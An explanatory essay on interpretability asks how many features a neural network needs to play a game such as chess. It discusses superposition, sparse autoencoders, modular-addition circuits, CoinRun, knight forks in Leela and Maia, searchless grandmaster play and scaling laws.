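# How many features does a single game or task require?

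## What a feature is, and three things that can be counted

A feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents and can use. "There is a knight on f3" is a feature of a chess position, and so is "the knight on f3 is pinned", which means that moving it would expose a more valuable piece behind it. Much of the work in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained networks, has gone into finding features. A network that plays a single game looks like the easiest place to find all of them, because the rules determine every situation that can arise. Researchers still disagree about whether such a network needs few features or a great many, and some doubt that the question has an answer. They disagree partly because they are often counting different things.

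### What goes into a chess network and what comes out

A chess position takes little space to write down. The board has 64 squares and there are 12 kinds of piece, six white and six black, so 64 × 12 = 768 yes-or-no inputs record which piece stands where. At most 32 are "yes" at once, and 32 are always "no" because pawns never stand on the first or last rank. A full description also includes whose turn it is, which castling moves each side still has the right to make, whether a pawn can capture en passant (a special capture available for one move only), and some bookkeeping for the rules on draws. Together these make up the raw state, the description of a position on which the choice of a move depends. A network's input domain is the set of all inputs it can receive, which for chess means the positions that the rules allow.

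Networks encode the raw state in different ways. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that takes in 64 short lists, one per square, each with 12 entries for the possible pieces. It turns the board round so that the side to move always plays from the same end, and it normally receives the seven previous positions as well. Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source chess engine built around a neural network, takes in 112 grids of 8 × 8 numbers, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). That makes 7,168 inputs, but 104 of the 112 grids hold the current position and the seven before it, and two are constants left over from an older design. The size of the input is therefore a poor guide to how much there is to know about a position.

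The network outputs a score for every possible move and an estimate of the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Monroe and colleagues arrange the move scores in a 64 × 64 table of starting and destination squares, with an extra provision for pawn promotions. Nobody writes the steps that turn the input into these outputs. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the moves and results from a large collection of games, and any features the network develops are a by-product of this process.

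A derived feature is one that a network or a person has to compute from the raw state, such as a fork, a passed pawn or an unsafe king in chess. The designer partly decides which features are raw and which are derived. In version 18 of the chess engine Stockfish, the developers gave the network extra inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, so it no longer had to work this out from the board. In version 19, they removed the redundant threat inputs and made the engine stronger by adding inputs for pairs of pawns. Other networks start with less than the raw state. Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, has to compute even the position of the discs.

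### How a network stores a feature

For each input, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called its activations. The length of that list is the layer's width. The chess model in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) has a width of 512, so we can think of a layer's activations as a point in a space with 512 dimensions.

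The most common account of how features sit in that space is that each has its own direction. When a feature is present, the network moves the point some distance along the feature's direction, and when several are present the movements add up:

activations = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Here w₁ is the direction of the first feature and f₁ is how strongly it is present. The account concerns only this last step. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the features themselves can be complicated functions of the input, and a pin clearly is one.

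A 512-dimensional space can fit at most 512 directions that are all at right angles to one another. A chess board has 768 piece-on-square properties, not counting tactical ones such as forks. If each property has its own direction, some of the directions must overlap. In superposition, a layer uses such overlaps to store more features than it has dimensions.

A sheet of paper can represent a layer of width two, with each point on the sheet standing for a possible state of the layer. If the layer has to store three features, such as a fork, a pin and a pawn about to promote, we can give each one an arrow of length one from the centre of the sheet, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. To read a feature back, we measure how far the layer's point lies along that feature's arrow and treat any negative result as zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses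 this arrangement to show the benefits and drawbacks of letting features overlap.

| Features present | Position of the point | Reading for fork, pin, promotion |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| Fork | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Fork and pin | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When a position contains only a fork, the point lies at the tip of the fork arrow. Its value along each of the other two arrows is minus one half, which counts as zero, so the reading is exact. The same holds for a pin or a promotion alone. When two features occur together, each is read at half strength. When all three occur together, they cancel out and the point lands where it would if none were present, so no method of reading could distinguish the two cases. Three features can therefore fit into two dimensions as long as they seldom occur together.

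Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements on their own. They trained networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were present nearly all the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks stored more than two, at overlapping angles. A layer's width therefore doesn't set a simple limit on the number of features in it. How much of this carries over to large networks is less certain. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

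Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define "feature" satisfactorily and offered three working definitions. For Barez and colleagues, a structure in the activations has to meet two requirements to count as a feature. It has to predict when some concept is present, and changing it has to change what the network does. The second requirement matters for counting because a property can be readable from the activations even if nothing later in the network depends on it, and a count that includes such properties will be too high.

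### Three ways of finding features

The oldest method is to inspect neurons, the individual numbers in a layer's activations. A researcher collects the positions in which one neuron is most active and looks for what they have in common. Often there is no obvious pattern, because the neuron responds to several unrelated things. Superposition is one explanation. Another, which Shi and colleagues illustrate, is that two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, so each neuron responds to both even though the features don't overlap. Either way, neurons are poor units for counting features. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked three chess players to rate, from 1 to 5, how consistent a pattern they saw in the positions that activated various parts of Leela's network. Neurons averaged 2.05,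 while units from a transcoder, a tool explained below, averaged 4.15.

To build a probe, a researcher names a property in advance, such as "white has a bishop on c4", labels many positions by whether they have it, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. Probes give clear answers about the properties they test, but they can only confirm properties that somebody thought of, so they are poorly suited to counting all of a network's features. A good score doesn't show that the network uses the property, and a linear probe can score poorly on a property that the activations do encode. Shi and colleagues analyze a case in which two rare features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. The best linear probe accounts for only half of the variation in each feature, however rare they are, while a readout with one simple nonlinear step becomes almost perfect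 as they get rarer.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no list of properties. An SAE is a small separate network that rewrites the activations of the network under study as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long learned list, its dictionary. For activations x,

x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ + b

where d₁ to dₘ are the m directions in the dictionary, the coefficient fᵢ(x) is zero or positive and measures how much of direction i the input calls for, and b is a bias, a fixed offset that is the same for every input. The sum is sparse: for any one input, nearly all the coefficients are zero. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, and a latent "fires" when its coefficient is above zero.

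Training balances two aims. In the standard version it minimises

(reconstruction error) + λ × (sum of the coefficients)

where λ is a number that the researcher picks. With a small λ, many latents fire at once and the sum matches the activations closely, but the result is about as tangled as the activations were. With a large λ, only a few fire and each is easier to interpret, and the sum loses part of what was in the activations. No setting is correct in itself, and Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on each of their two game-playing models, one for chess and one for Othello, to compare methods and settings.

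The researcher also picks m, the dictionary size, before training, usually as a multiple of the layer's width. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on the same two language models with dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072, doubling each time. The standard method also doesn't require the latents to differ much from one another. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that an SAE can therefore produce latents that are each easy to interpret but hard to tell apart.

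A transcoder has the same kind of dictionary as an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing activations.

Many papers call latents "features", and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes this as the dominant usage. This usage makes counting features look easier than it is. Some latents do closely match a property of the board. Karvonen and colleagues found one that fires when the player to move has a knight on f3, and another that fires when a rook threatens a queen anywhere on the board. Lin and colleagues checked the latents of their Leela transcoder against written rules, measuring precision (how often the latent is right when it fires) and recall (what share of the true cases it fires on). A latent for "opponent's knight" scored 100% on both. A latent they labelled "source square", for the square where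 the network's preferred move starts, had a precision of 88% but a recall of only 1.7%.

That latent may stand for something narrower that nobody has named, or it may be one of many pieces into which the transcoder has split a single feature, a known effect called feature splitting. We can't tell which from a table of latents. Good scores on the usual tests are also limited reassurance, because Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values did nearly as well on several of those tests as fully trained ones.

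### Three different counts

The number of features chess needs can be defined by the task, as the size of the smallest set of features from which a player could compute moves of a given strength. The strength must be specified because finding a legal move takes far fewer features than beating a grandmaster. The amount of calculation allowed must be specified too, because a program with unlimited time could search every line to the end of the game and would need only the raw state and the rules.

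The question can also be about how many features one particular network has learned. Training isn't designed to minimize that number, so a network can hold features that don't help it play, or several versions of the same feature, and two equally strong networks may hold different features. Nobody can observe the number directly, but neurons, probes and SAEs all give estimates of it.

The third number is how many latents a tool has. The transcoder that Monroe and colleagues trained on their chess network has 8,192, but this number primarily describes the transcoder rather than the network.

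The three counts can differ widely even in a toy task. Suppose a network is trained to classify the square of a single bishop on an empty board as light or dark. The task requires one derived feature, the colour of the square, which a single weighted sum of the 64 inputs can compute. But suppose the trained network first represents the bishop's file and rank, using eight directions for the files and eight for the ranks, all at right angles. It has then learned 16 features in addition to the one it needs. An SAE with 16 latents can recover them, with two firing for each position. An SAE with 64 latents trained on the same layer achieves a lower loss with one latent per square, because the reconstruction is just as exact and the sparsity penalty is lower for one firing latent than for two. Counting its latents would give 64 features.

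People have taken four positions on how many features a game requires. The first is that a bounded game needs only a limited number, because its raw state is small and its rules never change. The second, opposing position is that strong play needs a great many derived features, however short the description of the board. The third, more sceptical position is that there is no single number, because every count depends on the tool and on how finely one divides the properties. The fourth is that a principle can fix the count. Peng and colleagues argue this for language models, with a proof that, under stated assumptions, only one dictionary describes the activations efficiently.

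## The case that a bounded game needs a limited number of features

A chess network will only ever encounter twelve kinds of piece, counting each color separately, while a language model may encounter new names and slang at any time. This suggests that a chess network needs only a limited number of features. Several arguments support this conclusion, but they differ greatly in how much they prove.

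### A finite number of positions

The simplest argument counts properties. A yes-or-no property divides positions into those that have it and those that don't, so for counting purposes we can treat it as the set of positions that have it. "White is in check" is one set and "Black has a passed pawn" is another. A game with three positions has eight such sets, and a game with N positions has 2^N, which is finite however large N is.

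For chess, N is very large. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that the pieces can stand on the board in about 4.6 × 10^42 ways. Gourion (2021), in *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams without promotion*, notes that Shannon's formula ignores captures and promotions but includes many pawn arrangements that no game can produce. The computer scientist John Tromp (2025) gives a more careful estimate in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, using a numbering scheme for 8.7 × 10^45 candidate positions that is certain to include every legal one. Tromp drew two million of these at random and, with helpers, worked out whether a real game could reach each one. A little over 5% were reachable, which gives about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions, with a margin of error below 1%.

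Chess has about 4.8 × 10^44 positions, so the number of distinct yes-or-no properties of those positions is 2 raised to the power 4.8 × 10^44, which has about 1.45 × 10^44 digits. A network with one feature for each position, and the best move attached to each feature, would play perfectly with only 4.8 × 10^44 features. But even the transcoder of Monroe and colleagues has only 8,192 latents, so this lower limit is still too high to rule out any number of features that anyone has proposed.

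The smallest number of properties that could tell all positions apart is no more helpful. Each yes-or-no question can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so 149 well-chosen questions would identify any legal chess position. Tromp's numbering comes close to this, since any number in it fits into 153 binary digits. Those digits fully specify the position, but they would be a poor basis for choosing a move, because the value of the 90th digit, for example, has no simple connection with whether a king is safe. The same calculation gives 39 questions for nine men's morris and 566 for Go, using the position counts collected in *An Upper Bound on the Complexity of Tablut* (2021). These figures measure how much information it takes to record a position, and a network that receives the raw state already has all of that information.

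Finiteness doesn't distinguish games from language, because a language model that reads at most 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 also has a finite number of possible inputs. If chess needed only a limited number of features because it is finite, the same would be true of that model.

### A short program and a fast circuit

A better argument starts from how briefly we can define perfect play. Besides the rules, it takes two lines:

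- If the game is over, the value of the position is the result.
- Otherwise, its value is the best that the side to move can get among the positions one legal move away.

A perfect player works out these values and picks the move that leads to the best one. This procedure works on small boards. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) reports a solution for chess on a 5 × 5 board, which has about 9 × 10^18 legal positions, and describes its method as extendable to larger boards. Full chess has about 5 × 10^25 times as many positions, far too many to search exhaustively, but the definition is just as short. If a page of text determines the right move in every position, a network can seem to have very little to learn.

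A short program can run for an enormous number of steps, but a network has a fixed number of layers, and each input passes through them once. The network resembles an electronic circuit in which every part does its job once and many parts work at the same time. Turning a short program into a shallow circuit can greatly increase the number of parts.

Adding two binary numbers shows how. The method taught at school goes from right to left and keeps track only of whether there is a 1 to carry. A program for it is a few lines long, but adding 64-digit numbers takes 64 steps, each of which depends on the one before. A shallow circuit has too few layers to do these steps in sequence, so it has to determine every carry directly from the digits. A carry reaches a given column if both numbers have a 1 in some column to its right and every column in between has at least one 1. The circuit checks this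 for each pair of columns where a carry could start and arrive, which makes 2,080 pairs for 64-digit numbers. Someone who inspected the circuit without knowing what it was for would find all these small, separate conditions and might not realize that they come from a single rule.

Because a circuit accepts inputs of only one size, complexity theorists study families of circuits, one for each size. They call a family uniform if a single program can print the circuit for any size. The adders form a uniform family because a short program can print them all, even though the circuits grow without limit as the input size increases. A short description of a task can therefore describe how to generate the features without putting a useful limit on how many there are.

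A defender of the limited view could reply that we should count the rule, not its 2,080 instances. This is reasonable, and it would also shrink the count for Othello, where one sentence of the rulebook generates all 1,036 line patterns that make a move legal. But it helps only if the network's features come from a few rules. Nobody has a short program that generates a small, fast circuit for playing strong chess. A network that can't search to the end of the game has to use approximations instead, and we can't tell from the rules of chess how many it needs to play well.

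### Modular addition, a task with a small inventory

The limited view has better support from tasks where researchers have looked inside a network and found few features. The classic case is addition modulo a fixed number, which works like a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 20 = 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small one-layer transformer on this task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network saw 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers in training and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

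The researchers then worked out how. The network places each number on a circle and records its position as a cosine and a sine. The number a sits at an angle of 2πka/113, where k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers wind around the circle as they run from 0 to 112. From the positions of a and b, the network computes the position of a + b with the usual trigonometric identities. It then gives each candidate answer c a score of

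cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

On the circle for any single frequency, some wrong answer is right next to the correct one and scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer, so a small error could make the network choose the wrong one. The network therefore adds the scores from frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is 8 too high is next to the correct one on the circle for frequency 14 but far from it on some of the others. If all five frequencies count equally, that answer's total is 1.4, against 5 for the correct answer.

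The final step of the computation uses ten directions in a layer of 512 neurons, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything else from the layer's activations, the network's loss, a measure of its error, fell by half. When they deleted the ten directions and kept the rest, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. This is much stronger evidence than a list of patterns that look meaningful, because it shows that the list of features is nearly complete for this step. However, the researchers described the task as a simple one solved by a single circuit, and they expected larger models to use more and bigger circuits for harder tasks.

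Nanda and colleagues had described a "Clock" algorithm, in which the network adds angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that small changes to a network's design seemed to produce a different algorithm, "Pizza", in which the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' places on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the midpoint indicates the answer unless the two numbers lie opposite each other. In that case it falls at or near the centre and indicates nothing. Using several circles together makes up for this weakness. One Pizza network had six circles. Three of them gave 99.7% accuracy on their own, while the other three gave 16.7% and had little effect on the network's answers. Even here, a network can learn twice as many features as it relies on.

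In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped all the neurons that shared a frequency instead of examining neurons one at a time. In both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in such a group, and the points formed the same filled disc. They concluded that the Clock circuit doesn't arise naturally in practice. Networks of another design, which receive the two numbers side by side, used four dimensions per frequency. The researchers disagreed about how the network combines its features, but they all found circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) still describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of this task.

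The number of circles is less stable. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us find a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups share.

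McCracken and colleagues proved how many randomly chosen frequencies are enough for a given safety margin between the correct answer and the wrong ones. This number grows with the logarithm of the modulus (the number of hours on the clock). For an even chance of a margin of 0.1 per frequency, their formula gives 4 frequencies for a modulus of 113 and 12 for a modulus of one million. This supports the case for a limited number of features, because the number of frequencies only triples while the number of possible input pairs grows by a factor of nearly 80 million.

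But they also found that a network with one hidden layer and no learned representation of its inputs uses every available frequency, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113. A single frequency can also solve the task, but with such thin margins that networks rarely learn this solution. The number of frequencies for the same task can therefore be 1, 5 or 56, depending on whether we count what the task requires or what a particular kind of network learns.

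The small set of inputs does not explain the small number of features either. Early in training, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied had memorised its training examples without using the five frequencies. It learned the general solution later, under weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Their networks never learned it without weight decay or some similar pressure. The general solution exists because addition is extremely regular, in that raising a by one always moves the answer one step around the clock. Chess has no comparable regularity, since moving a rook one square may change nothing or may turn a win into a loss.

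### The hope that narrow tasks are simpler

Some researchers hope the pattern holds for narrow tasks more generally. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) suggest that narrow systems may be easier to understand mechanistically than general ones. They picture a network as a large collection of features, with circuits that build complex features from simpler ones. Any one task would use only some of these circuits, so they hope that the network's work on a particular task is "reducible to something less complex", even if the whole network is very complicated. They note that this could fail if a model's abilities come from one unified algorithm instead of many task-specific circuits, because there may then be no small part to separate out.

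Michaud and colleagues' own experiments suggest that a task can benefit from features that training on that task alone is very unlikely to produce. In one experiment, the input has four switches and a row of 64 binary digits. Each switch selects four of the digits, and the network has to tell whether the number of 1s among the selected digits is odd or even. The hard version has all four switches on, so 16 digits matter, while each of the four easy versions has only one on. Of 40 networks trained on a mixture of the hard and easy versions, 27 learned the hard version within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained only on the hard version learned it. Networks probably first learn the odd-or-even answer for each group of four, which gives them four derived features, and then combine those answers.

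Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and it concerns how hard features are to learn more than how many a task needs. It still suggests caution about low feature counts in narrow networks. A network trained on one game may hold few features because the game requires few, or because training never led it to learn the others. In the second case, we would expect the network to play worse than it could.

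### Varied data and the CoinRun experiment

The variety of a network's training data might determine how many features it learns, if the rules and the input format don't. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features at a given level of abstraction depend on variety in the training data at that level. For example, a network will usually develop interpretable features for objects if their arrangement in a game varies a lot, but not if it varies little. They reason that a network trained on data with little variety can rely on memorised shortcuts, which rarely make sense to a person, while one trained on varied data needs features that work in new situations.

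They tested this on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so the researchers could choose how many different levels a network trained on. They trained two networks for each number of levels, extracted eight features from each network, and had two researchers judge how many of the eight made sense. The table shows the results averaged over networks and judges.

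| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. They all received 64 × 64 pixel images of the same kinds of objects and chose from the same nine actions. Only the number of training levels differed. A network trained on 100 levels appeared to have memorised how long each one lasted, and its features focused on irrelevant objects in the background. So the format of the input isn't enough to predict what features a network will have.

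The evidence is fairly weak. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one judge found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven". The hypothesis is also about whether people can understand the features rather than how many there are, and a network that has memorised many shortcuts could easily have more features than one that has learned general rules.

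If the hypothesis is right, it partly supports the view that a bounded game needs a limited number of features. CoinRun varies the layout of objects but has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules of movement. The researchers found interpretable features for objects, while the simpler visual features seemed to be mostly memorised arrangements of colour. A closed game that offers little variety could therefore limit the number of general features a network learns. Chess has a fixed board and only 12 kinds of piece, but these combine into 4.8 × 10^44 positions, and a player has to understand the combinations. By this reasoning, the variety of positions is a reason to expect many features, even though the board has only 64 squares.

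CoinRun also shows how hard it is to list every feature a network uses. When Hilton and colleagues edited a network so that it could no longer use its buzzsaw feature, the share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. Making the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network raised the share to 32.2%. The edited network must still have been detecting buzzsaws in some way that the eight features didn't include.

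Supporters of the limited view would need a result for chess like the one for modular addition. They would have to specify a playing strength and an amount of search, list a set of features, delete everything else from the network's activations, and show that the network still plays at that strength. The list would also have to stop growing as they examined more positions with better tools. A list of a few hundred derived features, fewer than the 768 piece-on-square inputs, would clearly vindicate the view. A list of a hundred million would also be finite, but it would not support the view's more interesting claim that the number of features is small.

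## The case that strong play needs many derived features

The value of a chess position depends on future moves, and a network with a fixed number of layers can't follow every line to its end. People who expect strong play to need a great many features argue that the network must therefore recognise, from the board alone, many of the situations whose outcome a search would have found. Nearly every rule of thumb in chess also has exceptions, so the network needs further features to recognise those. Psychologists have made a similar argument about human masters, estimating that a master knows tens of thousands of patterns or more.

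### Too many lines to search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) puts the average number of legal moves in a chess position at roughly 30. If we count White's and Black's moves separately, there are 30^7, or about 22 billion, ways to play the next seven moves, and seven moves seldom finish a game. The Leela network that Monroe and colleagues tested performs 7.6 billion arithmetic operations to choose a move, which is less than one operation for each of those lines.

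Search programs avoid most of this work by pruning. Once a program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies. This cuts the 22 billion lines to about 837,000, but only if the program always tries the best move first, so it has to pick out that move before searching it. Even an efficient search therefore depends on features that identify promising moves.

Some positions are hard for any search, such as fortresses, in which the side with less material sets up a defence that the other side can't break. A search that looks 20 moves ahead shows only that the defence holds for those 20 moves. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a position in which a Leela network, without searching, finds the only move that reaches a fortress and evaluates the position as a draw. In another position, the network advances a pawn to trap a white rook on b3, but only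 if White has a pawn on b2. Because one pawn can decide whether a pattern applies, supporters of this view expect patterns to have many exceptions.

### How many features does a knight fork take?

A knight fork is a knight move that attacks two valuable pieces at once. A fork of the king and queen usually wins the queen, because the opponent has to answer the check first and the knight can then take the queen. Neither the king nor the queen can capture the knight, because neither moves as a knight does.

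A knight has two moves from a corner and eight from the centre. A knight with m moves attacks m(m − 1)/2 different pairs of squares, and each pair is one way to place such a fork.

| Moves available to the knight | Squares of this kind | Pairs attacked from each | Total pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| 6 | 16 | 15 | 240 |
| 8 | 16 | 28 | 448 |
| All | 64 | | 836 |

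The king can stand on either square of a pair and the queen on the other, so the king-and-queen fork has 1,672 placed versions.

Exceptions multiply this number. The fork fails if an enemy piece can capture the knight. Even if we consider only enemy knights, there are 7,824 ways to place the forking knight, the king, the queen and an enemy knight that can capture the forking knight. But the fork still works if that enemy knight is pinned to its king. The fork can also fail if the king's move uncovers a check from a piece behind it, which gives the queen time to escape. A network that stored every combination separately would need an enormous number of patterns for this one tactic.

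For each square, a network can compute whether a knight there would give check, whether it would attack the queen, and whether both are true. That takes 3 × 64 = 192 derived features, instead of the 1,672 needed to store each situation separately. The exception for enemy knights adds 64 more, one for each square on which an enemy knight could capture, instead of 7,824. When conditions are independent, a network can compute each one once and combine them, so each new condition adds to the number of features but multiplies the number of situations.

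The count for the basic fork can fall further, to three features, if we count directions in Leela's transformer networks. These networks keep a separate list of activations for each square and process all 64 lists with the same weights, so a single direction can mean "a knight here would give check" on any square. The figures of 1,672, 192 and 3 can all describe networks that detect the same forks.

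In a chess transformer, attention heads move information between squares. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that, of the 360 heads in a Leela network, 22 mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 do the same for bishop moves, and 29 for rook moves. Each of these heads works across the whole board, so the network doesn't learn the knight's move separately for every square, but it still has many heads for each type of move instead of one.

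In *Fork around and find out part 2*, Litman studied forks in the smallest version of Maia-3, a network that Monroe and colleagues trained to predict human moves. Litman edited real forks so that the knight gave check without attacking the queen, or attacked the queen without giving check. If the network had a separate feature for forks, the forking move should score higher than the check and the attack on the queen together explain. The difference was close to zero through most of the network and rose only slightly at the end. Litman also found that after removing one attention head, the network no longer ranked the fork first in 62 of 100 positions, and took this as evidence that part of the network is specialised for forks.

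Further tests overturned that reading. *Fork around and find out part 3* reports that removing the same head hardly affects forks by pawns. The head raises the scores of knight moves that make real threats and lowers those of pointless knight moves. A fork of king and queen is the most extreme case of such a threat. So this network's features seem to correspond to types of piece more than to the tactics named in chess books. For forks, the number of features required looks much closer to a handful of reusable ones than to 1,672.

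This weakens the argument from exceptions but doesn't refute it. Reusable parts help when the conditions are independent, as "gives check" and "attacks the queen" are, but they help less when the value of a move depends on the whole arrangement of the board. Nobody knows how often this happens in strong play. Lin and colleagues found a latent in Leela for checks that force the loss of a rook or queen, but it fired on only 11.6% of the true cases, so the network may divide up that tactic differently from the way chess players describe it in books.

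### Grandmaster play without search

Ruoss and colleagues showed in 2024 that networks can play chess well without a search program, which makes their play better evidence of how much they have to recognise for themselves. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which gave 15.3 billion examples. They trained transformers to predict these estimates. To play, a network scores each legal move and picks the highest-scoring one, without looking at any replies.

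The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level there, but only 2299 against other programs. These ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 100-point lead is expected to score about 64% and one with a 400-point lead about 91%.

The network must compute something that carries over to new positions, because it could not have done this by remembering old ones. It solved 95.4% of the puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had occurred in training. The overlap was about 15% for the ordinary test positions, mostly from openings. The network still falls well short of Stockfish, which scored 2711 in the same tournament with 50 milliseconds of search for each legal move.

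Monroe and colleagues later ran a tournament that included these networks and two of Leela's, all without search.

| Network | Parameters | Elo | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, small | 9 million | 2044 | 14.2 billion |
| Google DeepMind, medium | 136 million | 2257 | 215 billion |
| Google DeepMind, large | 270 million | 2299 | 427 billion |
| Leela, older convolutional design | 195 million | 2096 | 12.5 billion |
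| Leela, transformer | 191 million | 2374 | 7.6 billion |

In the Google DeepMind family, which Ruoss and colleagues trained, networks with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) played better, as we would expect if each network used its extra capacity for more useful patterns. But the two Leela networks are almost the same size and differ by 278 points. Monroe and colleagues attribute much of the newer design's strength to attention that adapts to the way chess pieces move. In a smaller experiment, a network with this kind of attention matched one with a standard design with about 60% of the parameters. This attention presumably lets a network use less of its capacity on the geometry of the board and more on other things. The number of parameters is therefore a poor proxy for the number of features, and we can't tell from this table how many features grandmaster play needs.

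The features behind this play may also be narrower than the playing strength suggests. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested the largest of the Google DeepMind networks on Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled positions. They report that its play fell towards amateur level. They also trained probes for six concepts, such as control of the centre, on standard positions. The accuracy of their most accurate type of probe fell by 4 to 11 percentage points on Chess960 positions.

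Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. The probe results support this only weakly, because they are based on just 40 Chess960 positions per concept and probes usually do worse on unfamiliar data. The drop in playing strength is stronger evidence. The pieces move as before and the input has the same format, yet the features that were enough for ordinary games were not enough for Chess960. The number of features chess needs therefore depends on both the positions the player has to handle and the strength required.

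### Rare patterns and larger networks

Suppose that useful patterns in a game follow Zipf's law, which describes the frequency of words in a language. In its simplest form, the tenth most common pattern occurs a tenth as often as the most common one, and the thousandth occurs a thousandth as often. If there were a million patterns, a network with features for the 1,000 most common would cover 52% of all occurrences. With 10,000 it would cover 68%, and with 100,000 it would cover 84%, so each tenfold increase adds 16 points. Strong play would then need a very large number of features, most of them rarely used.

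Studies of programs modelled on AlphaZero partly fit this picture. AlphaZero, from DeepMind, learned board games by playing against itself, with a network guiding a search. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained such programs of many sizes on Connect Four and Pentago, two games in which players try to complete a line. As long as they had enough computing power for training, strength followed a power law in the number of parameters:

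strength ∝ (number of parameters)^α

On the strength scale used here, a player twice as strong as another has two-to-one odds of winning. Elo ratings are proportional to the logarithm of strength, so each doubling of the network's size adds the same number of Elo points.

In a later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros looked for the cause. They counted how often each position occurred in the programs' games and found that the counts followed Zipf's law closely. Random play produced a similar curve, so the law comes largely from the way games branch out from a single starting position. They then tested an idea that Eric Michaud and others had proposed for language models, that a network learns separate skills from most to least frequent and a larger network learns more of them.

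The networks predicted the results of common positions better than those of rare ones, and larger networks did better overall. But the idea implies a sharp step, with low error on everything a network has learned and high error on the rest. Neumann and Gros found a smooth rise in error instead, probably because positions aren't separate skills. A single feature can help with thousands of positions, each of which may need dozens of features, so the existence of many rare positions doesn't by itself imply that there are many rare features.

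Rare positions are also not necessarily difficult. In Connect Four they mostly come late in the game, when few moves remain and a search can solve them quickly. The programs also used search, with 300 steps per move, so their strength doesn't come from the network alone. The largest Connect Four networks came close to perfect play, beyond which more features can't help. A small game can run out of useful patterns, but these experiments didn't include chess, so they don't show where that point lies for it.

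Oware and checkers, two other games in the study, give a further reason not to equate network size with useful features. In both, strength rose with network size and then fell. Because pieces leave the board in both games, many matches end in the same few positions. In Oware, the largest networks became better at judging these endings, which a search can handle easily, and worse at judging openings. The extra capacity had gone into knowledge that hardly helped the programs win. Neumann and Gros suspect that something similar happened in checkers.

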